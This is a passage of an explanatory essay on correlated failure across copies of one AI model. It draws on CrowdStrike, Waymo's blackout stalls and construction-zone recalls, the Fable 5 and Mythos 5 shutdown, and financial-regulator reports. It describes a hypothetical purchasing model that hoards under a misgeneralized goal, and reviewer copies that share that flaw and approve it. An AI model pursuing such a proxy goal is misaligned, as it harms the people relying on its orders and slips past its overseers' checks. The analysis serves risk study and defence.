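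According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), about 99% of its Windows sensors (the part of its software that runs on customers' machines) were online by the afternoon of 29 July, compared with the week before the update. CrowdStrike had noticed the fault and stopped sending the file in little more than an hour, but recovery to this level took up to ten days.

Copies of an AI model that run in the developer's data centres are closer to the GPT-4o case. Copies installed in vehicles, in factory robots or on a hospital's own servers could be closer to the CrowdStrike case, especially if the fault stops the device from receiving updates.

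### A checker with the same flaw

CrowdStrike checked the file before sending it out. Part of its software had a definition that listed 21 pieces of input data, but the code supplied only 20. The program that checked new files relied on the definition, so it approved a file that used the 21st piece. The sensor then tried to read data that did not exist, and Windows crashed. The check could not catch the mistake because the checker and the file were both based on the assumption that the code supplied 21 pieces.

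The same can happen when developers use one copy of a model to check another. Suppose a second purchasing copy reviews every order, and in tests it catches 90% of ordinary errors, such as a misplaced decimal point or the wrong part number. In a shortage, it approves nearly all the hoarding, because it also judges orders by whether they keep stock above target. The tests covered only errors that the reviewer doesn't share, so a developer who concluded from them that only one bad order in ten would get through would be wrong.

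Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply this reasoning to AI safety methods. Many developers rely on defence in depth, which means using several protections in case some fail. Dung and Mai imagine ten protections, each with a 10% chance of failure. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, it is 10%, the same as with a single protection.

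To see which case is closer to reality, they compared seven alignment techniques against seven failure modes, meaning conditions in which a technique might not provide safety. Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies now train models: training on people's ratings of the model's answers, training on another AI's ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. Training on people's ratings was prone to five of the seven failure modes. The other two were prone to the same five and to collusion between AI systems.

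Dangerous generalization from alignment training, the failure mode closest to goal misgeneralization, affected six of the seven techniques. The exception was Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals. Dung and Mai expect it to be less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, which gives companies a reason not to use it. They also see promise in combining AI debate and representation engineering, which have different weaknesses. In AI debate, two systems argue before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find and alter patterns inside a network that correspond to concepts such as honesty. But dangerous generalization is the only failure mode that clearly affects both techniques in Dung and Mai's table.

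Dung and Mai based these judgments on argument rather than experiment, and they call their analysis exploratory. They also left out monitoring, safety evaluations and methods designed for distribution shift, which are among the most relevant protections here. Two techniques can both be prone to bad generalization but fail on different occasions, for example one in a shortage and the other in an election. Two copies with the same weights are much less likely to fail separately, because a situation that misleads one is likely to mislead the other.

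A checker built on the same model can still catch some faults. In Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, separate instances that saw the evidence without the history of the task were much better at recognising real systems. A fresh copy can catch a mistake caused by a long and misleading context, but is much less likely to catch one caused by the weights, which it shares. For faults in the weights, a simple rule written by people, such as a limit on how much one firm can order in a week, may be a better check than a second copy of a very capable model.

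### Releasing an update in stages

A staged release would have limited the damage from CrowdStrike's file. The company already released new versions of its sensor in stages, but not the smaller configuration files. If it had first sent the July file to 1% of the machines that received it, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. After the outage, the company began releasing these files in stages too, with a waiting period between stages, and gave customers more control over when they receive updates.

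Releasing a model in stages helps only if the developer measures the right thing at each stage. The A/B test of GPT-4o was in effect a first stage, and OpenAI went ahead because of its results. Afterwards, the company decided to add tests for sycophancy, consider an early trial for volunteers, and let doubts about a model's behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good. In September 2026, it held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Catching a fault before release delays the release but keeps the fault out of customers' copies.

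Staging an update prolongs the damage when the update is a repair. Suppose the developer of the purchasing model sends a fix to 1% of copies on the first day, 10% by the second and the rest on the third. At $2 million of damage an hour, the copies still waiting would do about $91 million of damage in the first two days. Sending the fix to every copy at once would avoid this but might introduce a new fault everywhere. Switching every copy at once to an earlier version that has run for months without trouble is safer than sending them all a new fix, provided the earlier version does not have the same flaw.

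A larger weakness is that staged release is unlikely to reveal a flaw triggered only by a rare event that affects every copy. Suppose the first stage has 10,000 copies and lasts two weeks. If each copy independently met a situation that exposed the flaw once in ten years on average, the developer could expect about 38 of them to do so during the trial. But if the only trigger is a port closure that affects every copy and happens once in ten years on average, the chance of seeing it in those two weeks is about 0.4%. Adding copies would not improve those odds, because it would not make a closure more likely. For a 95% chance of seeing one, the trial would have to last about 30 years.

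The CrowdStrike flaw was present in a sensor version that the company released in February 2024, after its usual tests and stages. The company then sent out four sets of instructions that used the flawed feature, one in March and three in April, and all worked. None used the 21st piece of data, because each had a wildcard there, a symbol that accepts any value. The tests had used a wildcard in the same place. No staged release of the February version could have exposed the fault under those conditions, but a staged release of the July file would have exposed it within minutes, because that file triggered the fault and CrowdStrike controlled who received it.

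A developer can't make a port closure reach 1% of the world first, and can only simulate one, for example by giving a few hundred test copies false notices of delay and watching what they order. After the outage, CrowdStrike similarly began testing every field with something more specific than a wildcard. But a developer has no list of the ways the world might change to work through, as CrowdStrike's engineers had with their 21 fields.

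## When copies need human help faster than people can give it

Developers cannot test a model on every way the world might change, so many let a copy ask a person when it is unsure what to do. This works well as long as different copies are unsure at different times. If one event makes them all unsure together, requests arrive faster than people can answer them, and the waiting copies can themselves cause problems.

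### Ten operators and a thousand copies

Suppose that 1,000 copies each ask for help once in ten hours, and that an operator needs three minutes, or a twentieth of an hour, to deal with a request. About 100 requests arrive each hour, and the average number of busy operators is

100 × 1/20 = 5.

A team of exactly five would fall behind, because requests arrive at irregular intervals and the team would have no spare time to catch up after a busy period. Ten operators can clear 200 requests an hour. If the copies ask for help independently, Erlang C, a standard formula from telephone engineering, shows that fewer than 4% of requests have to wait and that the average wait across all requests is just over a second.

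Then a shared event raises the rate to four requests an hour from each copy. The ten operators receive 4,000 requests an hour and clear 200, so the backlog grows by 3,800 an hour. Keeping up would take 200 operators. A request that arrives at the end of the first hour has 3,800 others in front of it and waits 19 hours. If the event ends after two hours, the backlog is 7,600 requests. Once requests return to their normal rate, the operators can reduce the backlog by only 100 an hour, so catching up takes another 76 hours.

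As with failures, correlation barely changes average demand but makes the extremes much larger. An event like this that lasts five hours and happens once a year raises the yearly average from 100 requests an hour to about 102. A manager who staffs for the average would see no reason to hire anyone extra, while staffing for the event would mean paying 190 people to sit idle for all but five hours of the year.

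A larger fleet can leave its operators with proportionally less spare capacity. When 10,000 copies ask for help independently, the random bunches of requests partly cancel out, so about 64 operators give the same small chance of waiting that ten gave for 1,000 copies. The team is then only about six times larger for a fleet ten times larger. The ten operators could handle twice their normal demand, but the 64 fall behind once demand rises by more than 28%.

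These figures assume that a copy carries on with other work while it waits and keeps sending new questions. A car that has stopped in the road cannot do that. If each copy stops until it gets an answer, the queue can never exceed 1,000, but most of the fleet ends up in it. Let W be the number of copies still working, and t the time in hours since the event began. Working copies drop into the queue at a rate of 4W an hour and operators return 200 an hour, so

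dW/dt = 200 − 4W, which gives W = 50 + 950e^(−4t).

Half the copies are waiting after about 11 minutes. In the long run only 50 are working at any moment, and the other 950 wait nearly five hours for each answer.

Developers have options besides hiring more operators. If operators could answer in nine seconds instead of three minutes, ten of them would keep up with 4,000 requests an hour. When every copy needs an answer to much the same question, a developer may be able to answer it once for all of them. This is quick only if somebody has noticed that the questions are the same and knows a safe answer.

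### The San Francisco blackout

Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, faced a queue of this kind on Saturday 20 December 2025. Fortune reported that a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility PG&E's customers in the city. Traffic lights went dark along major roads, and police had to direct traffic.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a car may also ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but so many requests for confirmation came at once that a backlog formed. Cars waiting for an answer held up traffic on streets that were already jammed.

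Wang (2026) reported in *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* that city officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or more. Some accounts described these as more than 1,500 stalled cars. The number of cars was probably lower, because one car can stop several times and Fortune put Waymo's fleet in the city in the hundreds.

Stalled cars matter most when they block emergency vehicles. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, lists at least three that hindered emergency services. One or more held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

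The people trying to get the cars moved then had to wait too. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers made 31 calls to the company's hotline for first responders, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one dispatcher was on hold for 53 minutes. Waymo counted 62 cars that its roadside staff or tow trucks had to retrieve, and two more that first responders moved by hand. The remote staff, the hotline and the recovery crews made up Waymo's correction capacity, and the blackout overloaded all of them on the same evening.

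Waymo suspended the service on Saturday evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon. It told cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. It also began sending the whole fleet an update that gives cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively and Waymo can, in effect, answer their shared question once instead of thousands of times.

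### Too few people, or too slow a decision?

Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). The agents answer requests from cars, usually within seconds, and then return to a common pool. They do not watch or drive the cars.

In a letter to Senator Edward Markey that month, Waymo said it tracks requests by city, time of day and expected mileage to make sure it has enough staff. It did not disclose how often its cars request help, and argued that the number reveals little because the cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent replies. Tracking requests this way is sensible for planning around daily traffic patterns, but a substation fire doesn't follow those patterns.

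The way Waymo sorted and assigned the requests could have mattered as much as the number of agents. If each of the 7,000 crossings had taken a minute of an agent's time, the total would have been about 117 hours of work, which 70 agents could finish in under two hours if they did nothing else. This is a rough estimate, because the agents also served other cities, each handles only the kinds of request he or she is certified for, and some requests may have taken much longer than a minute.

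Bryant Walker Smith raised this possibility in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* soon after the blackout, and labelled it speculation. He had seen driverless car companies with poor systems for ranking and assigning requests when staff can't keep up. Such a system can make delays spiral beyond what the staff shortage alone would cause. Smith also noticed in the pictures that some robotaxis were blocking others. An agent who answers requests in order of arrival may then spend time on a car that can't move until somebody frees the one in front, so the company has to treat the cars as one system.

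Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, blamed an "operational management failure" in which Waymo could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. He told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began to have trouble.

The invented queue shows how much an early decision helps. Suppose the developer stops all new work at some point after the event begins, so no more copies join the queue, and the ten operators then free the copies already in it.

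| Minutes before new work stops | Copies waiting | Time to free them all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 120 | 36 minutes |
| 10 | about 460 | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| 30 | about 820 | 4 hours 5 minutes |
| 60 | about 930 | 4 hours 40 minutes |

Most of the benefit of suspending the service is gone within half an hour, so a manager who waits for clear evidence of a serious backlog will usually decide too late. The manager would do better with a rule set in advance, such as suspending the service when the average wait passes one minute. The rule would sometimes stop a service that could have coped. But suspending a taxi service early does fairly little harm because passengers can find another ride, though fewer can when trains have stopped as well.

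Koopman also asked what would have happened in an earthquake, when thousands of robotaxis might block the roads. An earthquake might also take down the mobile network, and Smith pointed out that cars without a connection could not receive any advice, however many agents were on duty.

One alternative is a fallback that doesn't depend on a human response. Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, requires that a truck stay safe if nobody responds to its request, for example by pulling off the freeway (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Waymo's cars can also look for a place to pull over if they lose contact. This kind of fallback works well for one vehicle but may work less well for several hundred on the same few streets, because they all need somewhere to park.

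### Overload is a different fault from a wrong goal

The blackout was a case of overload, not goal misgeneralization. Waymo had designed its cars to request confirmation before crossing a dark junction, so no proxy goal is needed to explain why they did. The company introduced these requests as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. The rule became harmful because the fleet had grown too large for it and so many cars followed it at the same time.

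The case is still relevant to correlated failure because it shows how quickly one event can occupy all the people who are supposed to correct the copies. It also shows that a common safeguard, having a system ask for help when it is unsure, works only if people have time to answer. And a copy with a misgeneralized goal may not be unsure. The purchasing copies in the earlier example would send their operators no requests during a port closure, because the hoarding rule already determines what they order. The queue would form at the suppliers' order desks and the hospitals' phones, among people with no power to change the model.

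Waymo's update involves a trade-off for the same reason. Cars that cross dark junctions more decisively need less human help, so the queue may never form. But each car then relies more on its own judgment, and people have fewer chances to catch a mistake. The trade-off is worthwhile if that judgment is sound, as the 7,000 successful crossings suggest it was in this case, but not if the model has a hidden flaw.

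At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo apologised and said it had improved its staffing for major incidents and its cars' software. It had also set up a system for prioritising problems, according to SFCTA. But its representatives would not say how long the stalled cars had obstructed traffic or when the company would have more capacity. City supervisor Myrna Melgar, quoted by KQED, called the support system adequate for the day-to-day but not for a disaster, which fairly describes a team sized for average demand.

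California's rules now address part of the problem. From 1 July 2026, a state law requires companies to run a phone line that connects first responders to a person within 30 seconds, compared with the 53 minutes one dispatcher waited. New regulations also create emergency zones that driverless cars must not enter and must leave if already inside, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The zones reduce the number of cars that need help, which is usually easier than finding more people to help them, but they do less for a car that has already stalled inside one.

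### Freeway construction zones

Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones in 2026 shows that a repair can reach every car in a fleet and still not work.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, describes Waymo cars driving into construction zones. One car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned freeway construction zone on 11 April, and five more did so on 19 April. The company restricted freeway driving until it had made some operational changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking closed lanes and into active construction. Waymo stopped its freeway service again. In a statement quoted by SFist (2026), the company said it expected to resume "soon", once it had worked recent technical lessons into its software.

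In June, Waymo recalled all 3,871 of its cars with the fifth-generation system that could drive on freeways without a driver. A recall is a formal notice of a safety defect, and a software download can be the remedy. Waymo estimated that 100% of the recalled cars had the defect, as you would expect when every car runs the same software.

According to the filing, the software may have given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The first cause sounds a little like a proxy goal, because a car that swerves skilfully away from one hazard and into a closed lane is driving competently but with the wrong priorities for the situation. The second is a failure of perception, which Shah and colleagues would count as a lack of capability. Waymo has not published enough about how it trained or programmed the system for outsiders to tell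 which cause was responsible, so the incidents are only weak evidence of goal misgeneralization, though they are good evidence of a common cause.

Waymo began repairing the cars with a software update on 16 June, and every car capable of driverless operation had it by 29 June. The update was meant to help the cars recognise construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards, and slow down when they might be inside one. Waymo also changed its operations so that remote staff could do more to help a car that had entered a zone. According to the filing, freeway driving resumed from 25 June, while other reports date the gradual return of passenger trips to late July.

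The next recall documents list eight incidents with closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 6 November, Waymo updated its software so that its cars would encounter fewer closed lanes (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Three days later, three cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones. In a separate incident on Highway 280, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic.

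California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November and announced the decision on the 17th. It cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). A spokesman told KQED that the cars kept entering construction zones despite the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*, 2026). The ban will last until Waymo can show that its corrections work.

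The company then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). On 19 November it filed two more recalls, each of which appears to cover its entire fleet of 4,488 cars. One was for cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, a fault Waymo had fixed in software before it filed. The other was for the problem with closed freeway lanes. By the end of the month it still had no final remedy for that problem and was keeping the cars off freeways.

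### Why reaching every car was not enough

The June update reached every affected car in 13 days, which few manufacturers of physical products could match. But sharing one system across a fleet only makes repairs faster, not better. If a thousand teams each repaired their own system, some repairs would work and people could compare them with the ones that failed, whereas an incomplete repair by a single team leaves the same fault in every copy.

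An incomplete repair can increase exposure to the conditions that trigger a fault. Before the update, Waymo had kept its cars off freeways, and so away from the closed lanes. Waymo thought the update had fixed the fault, so it let the cars back onto freeways, where they encountered closed lanes again. Rolling back the update would not have helped, because the earlier software had the same defect.

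No public account explains why the June repair fell short. It may have fallen short because engineers had only a few known cases to work from. The filing describes 13 incidents on three days in two metropolitan areas, but road crews close lanes in many ways, using signs, cones, barriers, parked trucks or officers on foot. A repair that handles the known cases may miss other kinds of closure. Developers of a purchasing model would face the same difficulty if they retrained it on one port closure and the next shortage came from a strike.

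The failures also came in clusters. Across the two sets of recall documents, Waymo reported 24 incidents between April and November. At least 15 happened on three days, with five on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November, most likely because several cars with the same software met the same or similar closures.

Flooding gave Waymo a similar problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty car that came upon an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April. Waymo issued a recall in May, but about two weeks later it had to suspend service because of flooded areas, SFist reported. The temporary remedy for the freeway lanes is more certain to work, because a car that never drives on a freeway cannot enter a closed lane on one. The developer doesn't need to understand the fault to use this kind of remedy, but must be able to recognise the situation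 and keep the copies out of it, which is easier with a freeway than with a shortage of parts.

Waymo's overall safety record is nevertheless strong. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban*, gives the company's figures for more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Compared with human drivers in similar conditions, its cars were involved in 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries, 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death, and 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the autumn construction zone incidents, and its cars still give more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets. Shared software is part of the reason for this record, since a driving improvement reaches the whole fleet just as a defect does.

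Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warned against drawing firm conclusions from these figures, because the software keeps changing and many of the miles were driven by older versions. The figures also average crashes over 270 million miles, so one very bad evening in a single city would hardly change them. Because they count only crashes, they leave out problems such as a parked robotaxi delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes.

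## What happens when a widely used model is switched off

Waymo could take its cars off the freeways because they could still use ordinary streets and passengers had other ways to travel. Many users of an AI model would find it harder to manage without it. A developer may still have to switch the model off if repairs fail and every earlier version has the same fault. A shutdown, like a rollback, requires no diagnosis, but it stops the copies' useful work.

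### Three measures of dependence

The cost of a shutdown depends mainly on three quantities. Let s be the share of a task that one model does, T the time needed to move that work to a substitute, and u the share of the model's work that people can do unaided in the meantime. If there are N jobs a day, a shutdown leaves

N s (1 − u)

of them undone each day until the substitute is ready.

Suppose a country's hospitals place 100,000 supply orders a day, 40,000 of them through copies of the purchasing model. Staff could place 30,000 of those by hand, so u is 75% and a shutdown would leave 10,000 orders unplaced each day. The hospitals have enough stock to absorb a backlog of 50,000 orders, so they can manage without the model for five days before they must cancel operations.

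If the substitute takes four days to set up, the developer can switch the faulty model off at once. If it takes ten, the model has to keep running for the first five while the hospitals prepare. With B as the largest backlog the hospitals can absorb, the wait before a safe shutdown is

T − B / [N s (1 − u)],

or zero if that is negative. Changing any of the three measures changes the decision.

| Change | s | T | u | Orders missed a day | Wait before shutdown |
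|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 4 days | 75% | 10,000 | none |
| Model does more of the task | 80% | 4 days | 37.5% | 50,000 | 3 days |
| Substitute takes longer | 40% | 10 days | 75% | 10,000 | 5 days |
| Fewer trained staff | 40% | 4 days | 50% | 20,000 | 1.5 days |

Doubling the model's share multiplies the missed orders by five, because staff can still place only 30,000 by hand. For the same reason, a shutdown would cause no missed orders if the model placed 30% of orders or fewer. An official who watched its share rise from 10% to 30% would see that a shutdown still caused no missed orders, and might not expect the steep rise above 30%.

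The developer can switch off some copies before others. When the model places 80% of orders, staff can immediately handle 30,000 of its 80,000 orders, so switching off three-eighths of the copies on the first day would add nothing to the backlog. If the copies all do similar damage, this would remove about three-eighths of the harm.

The example assumes that a faulty order is better than no order for a few days. That may be true if the model orders too many gloves, but not if it orders the wrong drugs.

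### Fallbacks that exist only on paper

Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, sorts a firm's uses of AI by what would happen if the firm lost them. A use is "substitutable" if another model or provider could take over with acceptable effort and delay. It is "degradable" if the firm could fall back on a reduced service, such as manual work or fixed rules, and "irreducible" if the firm has no workable fallback. Of the three measures, T is short for a substitutable use, and u is high for a degradable use that relies on manual work.

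Shelby's strongest warning is about relying on people to take over when AI fails. Firms often cite human oversight as their protection, but it works only if staff are available, still know how to do the job without AI and practise doing it. Where a firm has let the manual process lapse, Shelby calls the fallback "fictional".

Shelby gives the example of a financial firm that uses a language model to answer customers' first questions. The firm can switch the model off as long as its contact centre has enough trained people to take the calls. But it will be tempted to save money by shrinking the centre, and may not notice that it is also losing its fallback. In another example, a firm replaces the fixed rules that monitor its payments with a learned model and then dismantles the rules. It can no longer do without the model, although it could have kept the old rules working at some cost.

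In the hospital example, suppose the model and its share of the work stay the same, but the number of orders that staff can place by hand falls by a fifth each year. After three years, staff can place about 15,400 a day, and the hospitals can manage without the model for two days instead of five.

Firms also need a way to decide whether a model has failed. British financial regulators require firms to set an impact tolerance, the most disruption to an important service that they can accept, and firms commonly express it as a length of time. Shelby describes a lending model that answers every application promptly while its decisions get worse because the applicants have changed. The service never goes down, so a time limit is never reached. A purchasing model that hoards would also appear to be working normally. Shelby proposes setting a limit on errors as well, so that the firm decides in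 advance how bad the results must be before it stops using the model.

### How concentrated AI use is

Some of the most detailed public figures come from surveys of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, summarises them in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). When firms named their main suppliers of AI models in 2024, the top three suppliers accounted for 44% of the names given, up from 18% in 2022. The top three cloud companies accounted for about three-quarters of the names given for cloud suppliers.

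The 44% is a share of mentions, not of work. A firm that uses a model for one internal chatbot counts as much as one that uses it for all its lending, so the figure cannot be used to estimate s.

Other answers suggest that firms did not yet depend on outside models for much of their most important work. Outside suppliers had implemented 33% of AI uses in 2024, up from 17% two years earlier, but firms rated only about 16% of those as highly material. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models that firms usually buy ready-trained, accounted for 17% of uses, and firms rated about 12% of these as highly material. In a 2024 Swiss survey, more than 90% of the financial institutions that used AI used chatbots from AI companies.

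All these figures predate the rapid spread of agents in 2025, so dependence is probably greater now. More recent evidence is less precise. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a discussion among people from banks, technology companies and universities. One group had informally surveyed its professional contacts and found few alternatives for models and computing power. The minutes record members' views, not the Bank's policy.

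Outside finance, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that a few models underpin applications in health care, education and other fields, and that these applications together affect billions of people. It gives no share for any one model.

A firm may also depend on a model without knowing it. If it buys software from five companies that all use the same model, its suppliers look varied, but one shutdown would affect all five products. The Financial Stability Board suggests that authorities track this indirect exposure, as well as the cost and time of switching between AI services. The Board found little evidence that authorities were examining in depth how easily firms could replace those services. Its proposed indicators for dependence on AI suppliers do not include how much of the work staff could do by hand.

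### Wrong everywhere or missing everywhere

Regulators worry that a shared model could make the same mistake at many firms, and that many firms could lose access to it at once. Switching the model off to stop the mistake would cause that loss of access.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) describes the risks of relying on the same or similar AI models in lending and trading. If many lenders rely on the same flawed component, they may misjudge the same risks and lend too cheaply to the same kinds of borrower. When the mistake is discovered, several large institutions could lose money together and cut back their lending. The Bank compares this to the 2008 financial crisis, which investors helped cause by collectively mispricing risk. In financial markets, firms that trade on the advice of a few similar models might hold similar positions and all sell in the same crisis,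 pushing prices down further.

The Bank illustrates the second problem with an outage of one or more key models that leaves many firms unable to make time-critical payments. It notes that the CrowdStrike failure had already interrupted some important banking and payment services for a time.

The Bank does not treat either outcome as inevitable. AI might help firms manage their risks better, investment products tailored to individual customers might make investors behave less alike, and freely available models could reduce concentration. There is little evidence to settle the question. The Financial Stability Board received 28 responses to a survey of its members, but few of the authorities that replied collected data on whether AI was making firms' market behaviour more alike.

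Members of the Bank's consortium noted that trouble from an outage could spread within minutes, while shared errors might build up slowly and become apparent only when somebody compared firms. An official deciding whether to order a shutdown would therefore have to weigh an immediate, visible loss against a harm that is still partly hidden, and would be likely to leave the model on for too long.

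The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that problems with one widely used model could affect finance, health care and other critical sectors, and found little research on predicting or reducing such single points of failure. The 2026 edition adds that problems are hard to fix after deployment because fixing them disrupts the organisations that use the model.

Britain's Critical Third Parties regime lets the Treasury designate suppliers whose failure would threaten the financial system, and regulators can then set rules for them. But the Treasury would not commit to bringing major AI and cloud companies into the regime before the end of 2026. In April, Meg Hillier, who chairs the parliamentary committee that oversees the Treasury, complained that the powers were "sitting unused", according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*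 (2026).

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in July, called for the regime to be put into operation because advanced AI was increasing cyber and operational risks. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, noted in its commentary that "a precautionary shutdown of a shared service" could disrupt several firms at once. Shortly before, the US government had caused the shutdown of two of the world's most advanced models.

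### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it* that the Commerce Department issued the order under export controls. To make sure it complied, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer that night.

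Anthropic understood that the government acted because it had learned of a way to get round the safeguards on Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026), a policy institute, describes as the public version of Mythos 5. The case did not involve a wrong goal. The company objected that the technique revealed only minor, already known software flaws and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find such flaws too. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, and the company said it would restore access the next day (Washington Examiner, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*).

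The episode is a natural experiment in switching off an advanced model, but an easy one, because dependence was low by all three measures. Few customers could have handed the models a large share of any task, because the models had been on sale for only three days (Stan, 2026, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Customers had been working without them at the start of that week, and the order left all of Anthropic's other models available as substitutes. In the hospital example, every order could still be placed if a model that placed 2% of them disappeared.

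Anthropic wrote that it was recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", which describes how many people the model could reach rather than how many relied on it. The company apologised for the disruption but did not say which services had stopped or how many customers had moved to an older model or a competitor, so its statement gives no estimate of T or u. A model that firms had used for years might have been much harder to replace. An order covering every Claude model would have been a more severe test, because customers would have had to find a new supplier.

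The withdrawal is better evidence of how a shutdown happens. Anthropic switched the models off within about seven hours of receiving the order, faster than OpenAI's 24-hour rollback of GPT-4o, and customers had no time to prepare. Anthropic then needed more than two weeks to get permission to switch the models on again. In the hospital example, a developer could keep the faulty model running until the substitute was nearly ready. If the model were switched off without notice and the substitute took ten days, the backlog would reach 100,000 orders, twice what the hospitals can absorb.

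The government's order barred foreign nationals, but the shutdown cut off American customers too. Customers in other countries lost access because of a decision in which their governments had no formal part. British regulators sharpened their warnings about AI after the episode, according to Figueiredo (2026), in *UK financial regulators’ tone shifts on AI after frontier models access shock*.

### Outages and rehearsals

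Accidental outages give some evidence of what happens when people lose a model they have had time to get used to. The Financial Stability Board cites a 2024 working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao that found robust associations between ChatGPT outages and trading volume, the variability of returns, and the gap between buying and selling prices. These associations suggest that some investors were using ChatGPT to inform their trades.

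The link might have another cause. Dramatic news, for example, could overload ChatGPT with heavy demand and also change how people trade. The Board warns that cause and effect are hard to establish in this kind of research. Even if the outages did change trading, such short interruptions reveal little about how long a move to another model would take, because people who expect the service back by evening will usually wait for it.

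Firms can get better figures by rehearsing a shutdown. A hospital could turn its purchasing model off for a day and count the orders its staff failed to place, which would measure u directly. To shorten T, Shelby recommends building software so that a firm can replace the model behind it without rewriting everything else.

However, a firm that rehearses alone will underestimate T, because in a real shutdown its competitors would be switching too. Suppose one model handles 60% of a country's AI requests, and the only good substitute handles 20% and has enough spare servers for another 5%. A single firm could switch in an hour. If every firm tried to switch, the substitute could take on only one in twelve of the first model's requests, and the rest would have to wait for new servers. For a similar reason, members of the Bank's consortium suggested that tests may need to involve many firms at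 once, and UK Finance reports that the Bank is considering AI scenarios in which several firms are disrupted together. None of these tests would show whether the substitute has the same fault as the model it replaces.

A firm can reduce its exposure to outages and government orders by keeping a model with published weights on its own computers. The Financial Stability Board notes that such models can make firms less dependent on particular suppliers. But if the stored model turns out to be faulty, no supplier can switch off every firm's copy.

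## Whether using several different models reduces the risk

A substitute model protects a hospital only if it lacks the fault that led people to switch off the first one. A hospital can prepare by spreading the work over several different models from the start. Whether this lowers the risk of disaster depends on how many models must fail before the harm becomes serious, and on how likely they are to fail together.

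### Five models instead of one

Suppose every developer's model has a 5% chance of a dangerous flaw that testing does not reveal. If everyone uses one model, there is a 5% chance that every copy has the flaw. If five developers each supply a fifth of the market and their flaws arise independently, the chance that at least one model is flawed is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%,

while the chance that all five are flawed is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. On average, 5% of copies are flawed in either case.

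Using several different models therefore increases the risk of any disaster that a single bad system could cause. For example, if one model helping an attacker make a dangerous virus could be enough to start an epidemic, moving from one model to five would raise the risk from 5% to 23%.

In the purchasing example, by contrast, using several models reduces the risk. Suppliers have 100 million spare units, and a million hoarding copies order 150 million extra. If one model in five hoards, the 200,000 firms that use it order 30 million extra units, which the warehouses can supply. Three hoarding models order 90 million, so it takes four to empty the warehouses. The chance that at least four of five independent models hoard is about 3 in 100,000, which would make empty warehouses roughly 1,700 times less likely than if every firm used the same model.

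These figures change if developers tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that with probability ρ, something the developers have in common, such as their training data, decides for all five models at once whether they have the flaw. Otherwise each model's luck is its own. ρ is then also the correlation between any two models, and the chances become

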